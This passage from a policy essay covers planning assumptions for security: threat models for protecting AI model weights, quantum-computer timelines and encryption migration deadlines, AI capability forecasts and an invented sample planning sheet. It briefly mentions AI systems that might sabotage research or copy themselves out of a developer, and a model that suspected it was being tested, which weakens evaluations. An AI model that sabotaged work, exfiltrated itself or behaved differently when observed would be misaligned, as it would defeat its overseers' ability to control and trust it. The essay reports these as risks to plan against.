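American officials divide their duties at a nuclear site into those inside the fence and those outside it. An AI developer's model weights, by contrast, may be in use for training, research, the company's own work and customers' requests, sometimes on a customer's premises. Each use needs its own protection, and one forgotten copy on a poorly guarded server can make the other protections pointless.

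Attackers also change faster for AI developers than for nuclear sites. The NRC revised its description of the attacker twice in roughly 25 years, and the commissioners expected a period of stability after 2003 so that sites could adjust. RAND warned in 2024 that some attacks might become substantially more or less feasible. With good enough AI agents, a lone hacker with $10,000 could do the work of ten professionals and would belong in class 3. RAND's definition of class 3 would still be valid, but many more people would fit it, so a company might have to raise its security level even if its models were no more dangerous than before.

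The insider might also be the model itself. Thiergart and colleagues say a level 5 developer must consider AI systems that sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company. Many defences against spies would also work against such systems, but the draft leaves measures designed specifically for them to later editions.

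## A planning date for quantum computers that break encryption

RAND's classes describe attackers who could try to break into a company today. Governments are also preparing for an attack that would need a quantum computer large enough to break widely used encryption. As far as the public knows, no such computer exists yet. Governments don't know when someone will build one, but they have to tell thousands of offices when to be ready.

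Much of the encryption on the internet relies on arithmetic that is easy to do and hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the most common methods, a computer multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but only someone who knows the two primes can decrypt it. In RSA-2048, a common version, the product has 617 digits, and no ordinary computer can find the primes in a useful time.

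In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could find the factors of a large number. The method can be illustrated with 15. Dividing successive powers of 2 by 15 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8, 1, and then the same four again. Because the remainders repeat every four powers, the next step is to take half of four, which is two, and square 2 to get 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. (The method fails with some starting numbers, and the computer then tries another.) For a 617-digit number, the remainders take far too long to repeat for an ordinary computer to find the pattern, so that step needs a quantum computer.

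A similar method breaks elliptic-curve encryption, the main alternative to RSA. Computers use both to agree on a secret key at the start of a connection and to sign software and documents as proof of where they came from. Symmetric encryption, in which both sides hold the same key, protects the messages themselves. Quantum computers have a much smaller advantage against it. According to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), an attack on the common cipher AES-128 would still take about 2<sup>64</sup> sequential steps. But an eavesdropper can record a whole connection today, wait for a capable quantum computer, break the key agreement and read everything. Security officials call this "harvest now, decrypt later".

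### Mosca's rule

The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to change the systems, and *z* the years until a quantum computer can break the encryption. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some data will be exposed.

Suppose an agency's data must stay secret for 10 years, changing its systems takes 7 years, and a quantum computer that can break its encryption arrives in 12. The last messages sent under the old encryption would be exposed for 10 + 7 − 12 = 5 years, and earlier messages for less time or not at all.

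| Message sent | Must stay secret until | Exposed for |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Year 10 | Not exposed |
| Year 2 | Year 12 | Not exposed |
| Year 4 | Year 14 | 2 years |
| Year 7 | Year 17 | 5 years |

To avoid any exposure, the agency would have to finish within two years (*z* − *x*). If its data had to stay secret for 15 years, a message sent today would be exposed for three years, however fast the agency worked.

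Replacing digital signatures is less urgent than replacing encryption, because nobody can forge a signature with a quantum computer that doesn't exist yet. An agency that switches to new signatures the day before such a computer arrives will still have switched in time.

The rule needs a single value of *z*, which nobody knows. Suppose the agency gives a 25% chance that *z* is 8 years, a 50% chance that it is 12 and a 25% chance that it is 20. The average is 13 years, which gives an exposure of four years. But the exposures in the three cases are nine years, five and zero, and their weighted average is 4.75 years. Planning on the average date understates the danger because exposure never falls below zero, so the extra time in the last case doesn't reduce the exposure in the other two.

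### A hypothesis, a forecast and some deadlines

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has used the working assumption, for high-security uses, that a quantum computer able to break encryption will be available by the beginning of the 2030s. Manfred Lochter (2022) presented this date in *Quantum Safe Cryptography*, a talk to an industry forum, on a slide that describes it as "not a forecast but a risk management assumption".

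Lochter noted that the talk reflected his personal views, but the German government gave the Bundestag the same date. The government wrote that there was no general answer to when quantum computers would break encryption, but that the high-security parts of the state worked on the "hypothesis" that this would happen in the early 2030s.

The forecast is in a separate study for the agency. After progress in 2024, BSI estimated that quantum computers able to break encryption were likely within 16 years, or by about 2040, and that surprises could shorten this to less than a decade. The planning date is compatible with the forecast because a network that carries state secrets has to be safe even if such a computer arrives earlier than expected.

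The study called its 16-year estimate "conservative", which caused some confusion. In an online discussion, *BSI study "The status of quantum computer development"*, someone involved in the study explained that the estimate was conservative from the point of view of quantum research, and that the machine would exist within 16 years "with high probability". A reader replied that predicting a late arrival is pessimistic for the people building the machine but optimistic for security. Giving the probability as a number would have made the estimate clearer.

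Other governments have mostly set dates for finishing the switch to quantum-resistant encryption, without saying when they expect a quantum computer that can break current encryption. In May 2022 the United States set itself the goal of "mitigating as much of the quantum risk as is feasible by 2035". *Timelines for migration to post-quantum cryptography*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), offers "indicative timelines" for government, regulators and industry. The NCSC's announcement gives target dates of 2028 for finding vulnerable systems and writing a plan, 2031 for making the most important changes, and 2035 for finishing.

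A joint European statement in November 2024 recommended protecting the most sensitive uses by the end of 2030, according to BSI. Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* reports that the European Union's roadmap sets the same date for critical infrastructure.

Mosca's rule can be used to work out how late a quantum computer must arrive for each deadline to be safe. If an agency switches at the end of 2035 and its last old messages must stay secret for ten years, they are safe only if nobody has a quantum computer that can break the old encryption before the end of 2045. With a deadline of 2030, that date moves to the end of 2040, which is about when one would arrive according to BSI's study. Under the German hypothesis, data with a ten-year life needed new encryption by the early 2020s, before the United States had published any standards for it. BSI recommended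 new methods before the American standards body, NIST, had finished choosing its own.

### The machine gets smaller

Estimates of *z* depend on how large the machine has to be, and estimates of that size have changed a great deal. A quantum computer's basic units, called qubits, make frequent errors, so designers combine many physical qubits into each reliable "logical" qubit. The table gives estimates of how many physical qubits are needed to break RSA-2048.

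| Year of estimate | Hardware | Physical qubits |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Superconducting | 20 million |
| 2025 (Gidney) | Superconducting | Under 1 million |
| 2026 ("Pinnacle") | Superconducting, with many more connections | Under 100,000 |
| 2026 | Atoms that the machine can move around | 67,000–102,000 |
| 2026 | "Cat" qubits, which resist one kind of error | 22,593 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison. The requirement fell at least twentyfold in six years, or by half about every 17 months, with no improvement in the assumed hardware.

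The later rows depend on smaller machines that may be harder to build than larger, simpler ones. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) leaves such designs out of its own comparison. It notes that Pinnacle would need nearly a month to break one key, and that each qubit would need ten connections, not all of which fit on a flat chip.

The atomic figures come from *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026), where the higher number allows more steps to run in parallel. The smallest design in the table, from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), would take 3.14 days, while a version with about 611,000 cat qubits would take an hour and a quarter.

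Quantum computers may break elliptic-curve encryption first. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* describes an estimate that this would take fewer than half a million superconducting qubits and a running time of minutes. The researchers who made the estimate withheld their circuits but published a mathematical proof that the circuits had the properties they described. Another team openly published a comparable construction in June 2026.

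According to the Swiss NCSC, IBM's largest processor in 2022 had 433 qubits, and the company planned to build a machine with 100,000 by 2033. The planned machine would be 200 times too small to break encryption by the 2019 estimate, but large enough by some of the 2026 estimates if its qubits were of the right kind. Most of the increase in the danger came from the fall in the estimated number of qubits needed, which an official tracking only the size of quantum computers would have missed.

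Governments therefore need warning signs, which Assumption-Based Planning calls signposts, for advances in the mathematics as well as the hardware. Either kind of advance may be hidden, because researchers have begun to withhold details and a state that could read its rivals' messages would have strong reason to keep that secret. Britain hid its success against Germany's Enigma machine for almost thirty years.

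### The American dates move forward

President Trump's order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), signed on 22 June, set earlier deadlines for the government's most valuable and sensitive systems. Those systems must use quantum-resistant methods for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. The order requires officials to propose, within 180 days, a rule that would make contractors comply with the new standards by the end of 2030. It gives no date or probability for a quantum computer that can break encryption.

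Two days later the White House budget office (OMB) sent agencies their instructions. Its director, Russell Vought (2026), repeated the 2022 goal almost word for word in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* but changed the year from 2035 to 2030. The new date applies only to priority systems, and the rest have until 2035, so an official who reads only the objective could think the whole deadline had moved. National security systems have a separate timetable, and ExecutiveGov's *GAO* reports that new commercial ones must support the new methods from 2027.

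The fall in the estimates may have prompted the change, but the new date may also partly reflect how fast agencies can do the work. FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* points out that NIST had not published its first standards when the 2035 goal was set. NIST published them in August 2024, so by 2026 agencies had standards to switch to.

The date is still demanding. In October 2026 NIST noted that earlier changes of encryption had taken 10 to 20 years to go from a new standard to full use, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. Counting from August 2024, that would mean full use between 2034 and 2044. NIST will discourage the old methods after 2030 and forbid them in federal systems after 2035. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer at the Department of Energy, nevertheless told FedScoop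 that 2031 was "too late. Way too late", because adversaries are already collecting data.

American agencies also differ in how urgent they make the danger sound. OMB says in its memorandum that a quantum computer able to break encryption may arrive "in the coming decade". GAO reported in October that experts thought the probability of one within ten years "is low", as quoted in The National's *US failure to prepare for rise of quantum computers could be 'catastrophic'* (2026). Both can be true, since a 10% chance, for example, is low but still means it may happen. But the expert forecasts charted in GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) date from December 2024, before Gidney's paper and all the 2026 results.

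Google's deadline for changing its own encryption seems to have been reported as a forecast. In October 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol and US Spending Watchdog Sound the Alarm Over Quantum Threats* reported that Google had predicted a quantum computer able to break encryption could arrive as soon as 2029. In November, Google policy analyst Eugenia Lostri told congressional staff that 2029 was the company's target for changing its encryption, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*. Lostri's account is probably more reliable. A company with secrets to protect has to finish changing its encryption years before it expects such a computer, so a 2029 deadline suggests a later arrival.

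### Whether agencies did the work

The first task under the 2035 goal was to list the systems that use vulnerable encryption. OMB told agencies in late 2022 to do this every year. The first lists were uneven, and Nick Polk, an official working on them, admitted in 2023, "We didn't get it perfect the first time" (FedScoop's *Federal agencies take ‘most important’ first step with inventorying cryptography*).

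GAO then checked 24 large agencies and sent them its findings in September 2025. MeriTalk's *GAO* summarises the public version.

| Task | Agencies that completed it | What the others had done |
|---|---|---|
| List vulnerable priority systems | 1 | 22 had incomplete lists, 1 had none |
| Work out the cost | 0 | 21 had figures they knew were inaccurate, 3 had none |
| Test the new methods | 0 | 1 had looked for suppliers |

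Most of the lists left out some systems with information that would still be sensitive in 2035, according to Biometric Update's *GAO finds US agencies unprepared for quantum threats to digital identity*. Mosca's rule would put those systems first because their *x* is large. The government estimates that changing its priority systems would cost about $7.1 billion, but it based that estimate on the agencies' inaccurate figures.

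The audit came before the 2026 order, so it cannot show how agencies responded to the order's earlier deadlines. Agencies have met some of these deadlines, but those tasks were easy. OMB had 90 days to issue its instructions and did so in two days. It gave the General Services Administration 60 days to set up a working group on digital identity, and the group first met after 49 days, with 17 agencies present (GSA (2026)). Agencies' full plans were due on 22 October. Outsiders will find progress hard to follow because the system for tracking the yearly lists is not public, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Agencies Go Beyond Planning as Post-Quantum Deadlines Near*.

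### Did the date speed up the work?

The 2035 goal probably allowed some delay. Officials at 15 of the 24 agencies told GAO that it was too early to use automated tools for finding vulnerable encryption, or that they were waiting for the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to choose some. CISA had published a strategy for such tools in September 2024.

"Too early" was a reasonable answer if 2035 was the only date that mattered. An agency that needs seven years and must finish by the end of 2035 can start at the end of 2028, so in September 2025 it had more than three years to spare. If the deadline was the end of 2030, the same agency should have started by the end of 2023. The 2035 goal was still better than the Ten Year Rule after 1928, because its date was fixed and the spare time shrank each year.

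The distant date does not fully explain the agencies' lack of progress, because 23 of the 24 failed to complete the lists, which were due every year. Eighteen agencies said they lacked people who understood encryption, a shortage that an earlier deadline would not fix, and none of the 18 had a plan to find them. It was also unclear who was in charge. GAO had recommended in an earlier audit that the National Cyber Director lead the national strategy, but in August 2025 the director's office said its answer would depend on its next head.

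Agencies also had a good reason not to rush the switch to new encryption methods. Techzine reports that in 2022 two researchers at KU Leuven broke SIKE, one of the methods NIST was considering, in 62 minutes without a quantum computer. An agency that had switched to SIKE alone in 2021 would have made its secrets easier to steal.

Agencies can reduce this risk by combining an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. BSI recommends this, while OMB allows it but considers it a complicated stopgap. OMB also wants agencies to build systems in which they can replace the encryption without rewriting the software. This helps whether the machine arrives in 2032 or 2045, and also if someone breaks one of the new methods first. But agencies have to find the old encryption before they can make it replaceable, and in 2025 most did not have a complete list of where it was.

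## Shared assumptions about AI timelines and threats

By late 2026 the United States, Britain and the European Union had all published dates for replacing vulnerable encryption, but none had published a comparable date for AI. Governments have commissioned tests and scenarios and set up committees, but none of the public documents below binds several agencies to one *AI timeline*, an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability.

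### What governments have in writing

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) has the backing of about 30 governments, more than any other document on the subject. More than 100 experts wrote it, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They thought AI progress up to 2030 might slow down, continue at its current pace or accelerate, and did not choose between these paths. They also made no policy recommendations, so a ministry that agrees with the whole report still has no date to plan for. The British government's AI Security Institute tests new models for dangerous abilities. Its results help ministers understand current models, but are not planning assumptions for 2029.

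According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, American intelligence agencies used their March 2026 annual threat assessment to call China the most capable competitor in AI and said it aims to displace the United States as world leader by 2030. Like the 2027 date for Taiwan, the 2030 date is a rival's goal, not a forecast of what AI will be able to do by then.

The deadlines in the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy are for adopting AI. Lokmat Times' *Must ensure America's military AI dominance so no adversary can exploit* (2026) reports that the strategy consists of seven projects, each with one accountable leader. DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that in a June memorandum, the president also told agencies to protect the leading models and their data centres from foreign adversaries.

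Congress has come closest to asking for a shared assumption. In December 2025 it passed *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), which told the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The members include the deputy secretary, the second-ranking officers of the armed services, and the officials in charge of weapons buying, intelligence and the budget. The committee must analyse how technologies that could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) are forecast to develop and what adversaries might do with AGI, and draw up measurable goals to guide budgets. The deputy secretary must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part.

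This work could produce a common date, and the people drafting it would have the authority to make the services use it. But the date would bind only the Defense Department, and the committee's legal authority ends on 31 December 2027.

CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describes another American group, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). That period ends on 12 February 2027, twelve days after the Pentagon's deadline. The president's science advisers will write a report for the task force on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The task force could set one assumption for the whole government, or publish one that differs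 from the Pentagon's.

American agencies already have to use the same name for AI. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The full text, published in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" but keeps the existing legal definition of AI. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability, so an official who reads "superintelligence by 2028" could now think it refers to AI the office bought years ago.

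Canada has scenarios. On 26 March 2025 the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and company representatives took part. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe the five scenarios for 2030:

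- AI stalls at about its current level.
- AI becomes much more capable but stays below AGI, and society depends on fragile systems.
- Two or more rivals each control a superintelligence.
- A single actor controls the only one.
- Nobody can control it.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that governments must prepare for the possibility of AGI, or something stronger, within five years, and that it might take only one or two. They give no probabilities, and their report is not an official Canadian position.

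*Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) calls for the president of the European Commission to order an AGI Preparedness Report that would give EU institutions and member states shared assumptions. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and says it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. When the paper was written, the EU's AI plans were spread across several departments and national governments, with little coordination.

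The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has given an example of an unexamined assumption. She told a budget conference in 2025 that when officials negotiated the current seven-year budget, they thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. Now they expected it "already next year", 24 years earlier.

### Forecasts in November 2026

The most detailed public forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Its forecasters use three milestones:

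- An *automated coder* is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* is one that a company would choose, with no human researchers at all, over a team of the best human researchers with no AI.
- A *top-expert AI* is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

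These dates can change quickly. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The median is the date he thinks the milestone is equally likely to come before or after. His colleague Eli Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to Kokotajlo (2026). A ministry that needed two years to prepare and planned around Kokotajlo's median could have waited until late 2027 to start under the old date, but would have had to start by mid-2026 under the new one.

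Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the forecast dates hardly changed in August. Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman AI researcher soonest of the group, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert AI would arrive before 2028. The forecast for the AI researcher assumes that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development.

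The main reason for the change was a report that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had published five days earlier. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) recounts that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI itself, though they would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

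They then estimated the date of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Run the group's model, keeping only the simulated futures that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent trend in how well AI chooses experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much each gain in general ability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
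| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in staff's own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The estimates cover about 16 months. They are also less independent than five rows suggest, because several of them rely on information from Anthropic.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's finding but objects to how forecasters use it. METR studied how AI speeds up AI research, and had no evidence on whether an AI that excels at this research would soon excel at everything else. Doing so might require data from other fields that is slow to collect.

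Suppose two people both gave a 20% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and both raised it to 60% after reading the METR report. The first thinks there is a 70% chance that top-expert AI would then follow before the end of the year, so their overall chance of top-expert AI in 2027 rises from 14% to 42%. The second thinks the chance of that further step is only 10%, so their overall chance rises from 2% to 6%. Both learned the same thing from the report, but their overall estimates still differ by a factor of seven. Tadepalli suspects that extra computing power for experiments caused part of the acceleration.

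Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters rely on test tasks with clear right answers, while real work is messier. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has not published figures of the same quality. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from looking at different companies, and comparable figures from all three would help settle it.

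Other views widen the range in both directions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or somebody will overthrow the government. The magazine calls this fear an outlier. Some sceptics expect AGI in ten to twenty years, and others think the idea is too incoherent to put a date on.

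Forecasts with dates can at least be checked against events. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the measurable predictions in the AI 2027 scenario were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the rapid advance to superintelligence that the scenario placed in 2027 would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

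### What to watch

If forecasts can move by more than a year in one season, agencies need signposts that show when to revise an assumption. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, discussed this with about 80 officials, researchers and industry representatives in September 2025. Its *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) suggests watching for abilities that matter to governments, such as automating much of research and development, working alone for long periods, and contributing to military decisions. It treats academic tests as a poor substitute.

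The length of task that AI can complete is one candidate measure, and METR already tracks it for programming. But officials would still have to choose a threshold. In April, Kokotajlo estimated that the length was doubling every four months, and he lowered the length he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one. At that rate of doubling, lowering the threshold alone brings the forecast date for an automated coder forward by about six months. Officials should therefore fix the threshold before the results arrive.

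The speed of research inside the leading companies is a more direct sign, but outsiders can measure it only if a company gives them access. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report because that evidence could have helped competitors. According to Stan, the American task force is building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and similar incidents. A company could comply fully without telling the government that its research had doubled in speed.

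A measure called *perplexity* became the subject of a public dispute in late 2026. It describes how well a model predicts the next word of a text it has not seen, and lower values mean better predictions. A model that always gives the correct word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives it a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. The loss, a closely related quantity, is the logarithm of perplexity.

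OpenAI published its record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. METR calculated from it that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, then proposed that companies agree on limits to AI's abilities, measured by perplexity, and raise those limits only after showing adequate safeguards.

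On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. He criticised perplexity as a measure, arguing that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. A company could then make its models much better at hacking or research while staying under the limit.

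These objections are stronger against a limit than against a signpost. A company gains nothing by gaming a number that officials only watch, and a sudden fall in perplexity could give officials months of warning before a product appears. But if the signpost triggers expensive rules, companies have a reason to game it. OpenAI measured perplexity on its own code, but officials would need to use the same text for every model, because some texts are easier to predict than others.

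Tests of how models behave have a different weakness, which is that a model may suspect it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reports that an early version of Anthropic's newest model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in a test. Good behaviour in such a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. No single measure is enough, so a sensible sheet would name at least two from different companies.

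### A sample sheet

The table shows what the invented country's cabinet office might issue in December 2026. The probabilities and thresholds are made up, but the range is about as wide as that of the published forecasts.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | Plan as if, from 1 January 2029, somebody in the world has AI that matches top human experts at virtually all computer work, including hacking and designing viruses. |
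| Status | A planning assumption. It lapses if the leading developers agree to slow down. |
| Probability range | 15–70% that the statement will be true by that date, with low confidence |
| Evidence | Faster research at one developer, with key data withheld. Slower growth than forecast in the tasks AI completes at two others. |
| Dissent | The labour ministry puts the chance at 10%, because faster AI research does not supply the data AI would need for other jobs. |
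| Owner | A named official in the cabinet office with no AI projects to fund |
| Signposts | Sooner: outside researchers find any developer progressing at three times its old rate. Later: the length of task that AI completes in real work fails to double during 2027. |
| Expiry date | 30 June 2027, unless ministers renew it after a review |
| Dependent plans | Cyber agency's night shift, health ministry's DNA checks, energy ministry's control computers |

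The condition about a slowdown matters because an agreement to slow down would change the date without showing that the forecast was wrong, as happened with NSC-68 and its 1954 date. The sheet prints the dissent and the reason for it so that readers can tell what evidence would settle the disagreement. The assumption lapses on its expiry date unless it is renewed, whereas the British assumption of 1928 continued unless ministers ended it.

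Six months is a short time to keep a planning assumption, but a review does not have to change every plan. The next table shows when each agency would have to start for each of three possible dates.

| Agency and action | Time needed | Start for January 2028 | Start for January 2029 | Start for January 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber agency: train a night shift to respond to attacks | 3 months | October 2027 | October 2028 | October 2034 |
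| Health ministry: make firms that sell made-to-order DNA check their customers | 1 year | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2034 |
| Energy ministry: replace the control computers in 70 power stations | 7 years | January 2021 | January 2022 | January 2028 |

The cyber agency can wait to start a night shift, because it would be paying staff who had nothing to do. It needs the sheet to include a signpost that appears at least three months before the danger.

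The health ministry depends most on the date. If the cabinet office chooses 2028 instead of 2029, the ministry has to start next month instead of in a year. It also cannot rely on a signpost that might give only nine months' notice.

The energy ministry is already late for both 2028 and 2029. Even if it starts in January 2027, it will not finish until January 2034, so moving the date from 2029 to 2031 would not change when it should begin. The sheet is still useful because the ministry has to report the gap. If it replaces the computers at ten stations a year, 20 stations will be ready by January 2029, and it can choose the 20 whose failure would do the most harm. At the others, it can disconnect the most dangerous controls from the internet and train staff to run them by hand. Without an agreed date, the ministry might have replaced the computers in the cheapest order.

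### Steps that pay off on any timeline

Many of the experts at the Federation of American Scientists' forum warned against basing policy on any single timeline for AGI, because forecasts have a poor record and people keep changing the definition. They preferred "no-regrets" actions, which are useful whenever advanced AI arrives. The organisers' list of these actions includes exercises, government testing of models, and regular exchanges of information with AI companies. It also includes a coordination centre modelled partly on the American counterterrorism centre, which combines intelligence from many agencies.

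This is good advice for a government's first actions. The cyber agency's night shift would help against ordinary hackers, and an exercise costs little. Dibb's "core force" for Australia and Britain's preference for generic emergency supplies were based on similar reasoning.

A government that has agreed on a list of useful actions still has to decide how much of each to buy, and in what order. Suppose it can afford either a model-testing team, which will be ready in six months, or university places for security engineers, who will graduate in 2031. Both are useful on any timeline. The testing team is clearly more urgent if top-expert AI arrives in 2028, but the engineers may be the better choice if it arrives in 2040. Choosing one therefore means making an assumption about the date, even if nobody writes it down.

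The experts also proposed something close to a shared assumption. They wanted common definitions and signposts, and warned that without a shared understanding of how AI might develop, governments would only react to events. A sheet of shared assumptions could start with the no-regrets actions and use the assumed date to plan the more expensive ones.

### Are the forecasts good enough?

Good evidence supports the objection that AI forecasts are too weak for policy. The AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance to something its developers believed had happened three months later. Much of the evidence for the new forecast is secret, and METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation to study Anthropic. Mother Jones reports that one sceptic found METR's report "missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is very alarmed, also wants far more and better concrete evidence.

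How much this matters depends on how a measure's cost compares with what it would save. Say the health ministry's DNA checks cost 10 million and would save 200 million if the assumption proved true. They are worthwhile above a 5% chance, so even the labour ministry, which puts the chance at 10%, should agree to them. Replacing every control computer early might cost half as much as it would save, which makes it worthwhile only above 50%. The energy ministry would be right to say that a range of 15–70% cannot settle that question. Replacing only the computers at the most important stations could still be worthwhile, because the saving there is largest compared with the cost.

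A ministry that refuses to use an AI forecast still relies on one implicitly. An energy ministry that signs a seven-year contract without mentioning AI is assuming that AI will not change the threat much before 2034, which is a stronger claim than most sceptics make. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates claims about the direction of AI from claims about its speed and the size of its effects. Agencies that accept only the claims about direction can still write an assumptions sheet with a wide range and a late date.

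The greater danger is that agencies give the sheet too much weight and neglect their own evidence, as in Morris and Shin's model. This matters most for bodies with evidence of their own, such as Britain's AI Security Institute or an intelligence agency, which might quietly adjust their findings to match the official date. A government could reduce this risk by collecting these bodies' estimates before showing them the draft, and by printing the full range of estimates.

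If a government told every agency to prepare for 2027 and nothing happened that year, the agencies would also be less likely to believe its next warning. Canadian diplomats had a similar fear in 1951. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes the crucial events will come in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later. By that standard, the energy ministry's plan needs both the early work on the worst stations and the full replacement by 2034.

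### Could a published date feed a race?

If the United States announced that it was planning for top-expert AI by 2029, China might conclude that Americans expected to build it by then, and speed up its own work or try to sabotage theirs. American officials would notice and speed up in turn, and the AI might arrive before 2029 with less testing, partly because of the announcement. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' forum worried about this kind of escalation, in which states take destabilising steps to gain an advantage in AI or deny one to a rival.

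American officials already talk about AI as a race, though they have no agreed date for it. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth promised in January to "win this race" in military AI. *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, in the Hindustan Times, quotes Clayton as saying, "The risk of not being first is high." If Clayton's task force wrote the shared assumption about timelines, agencies might well read its date as the deadline for winning.

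Rivals would have reason to take an official date more seriously than the AI Futures Project's forecasts, which they can already read online. An official date has more authority, and a rival would reasonably suspect that it rested on secret evidence. But an American planning date would change little in Beijing if some of the forum's participants are right. They thought that competition between companies was driving the pace, with governments mostly responding to it, and that China was concentrating on spreading existing AI through its economy. They also warned that this could change as AI became more capable.

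Governments could keep the sheet secret, but the power station operators and DNA suppliers who have to act on it need to know what it contains. One compromise, based on the law on the Pentagon's committee, is a public report with a classified annex. The public report could contain the statement, the date and the protective measures, and the annex could contain the intelligence on particular countries.

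The wording probably matters more. A sheet that begins "China will have" encourages a race, whereas the sample says "somebody in the world", which includes the government's own companies. The plans that depend on the sample's assumption are also all defensive. A shared assumption could help negotiations. Cass-Beggs and da Mota want rival powers to cooperate against AI that nobody can control, and two governments that both expected such AI within a few years would have a reason to talk, provided both feared the technology more than coming second.
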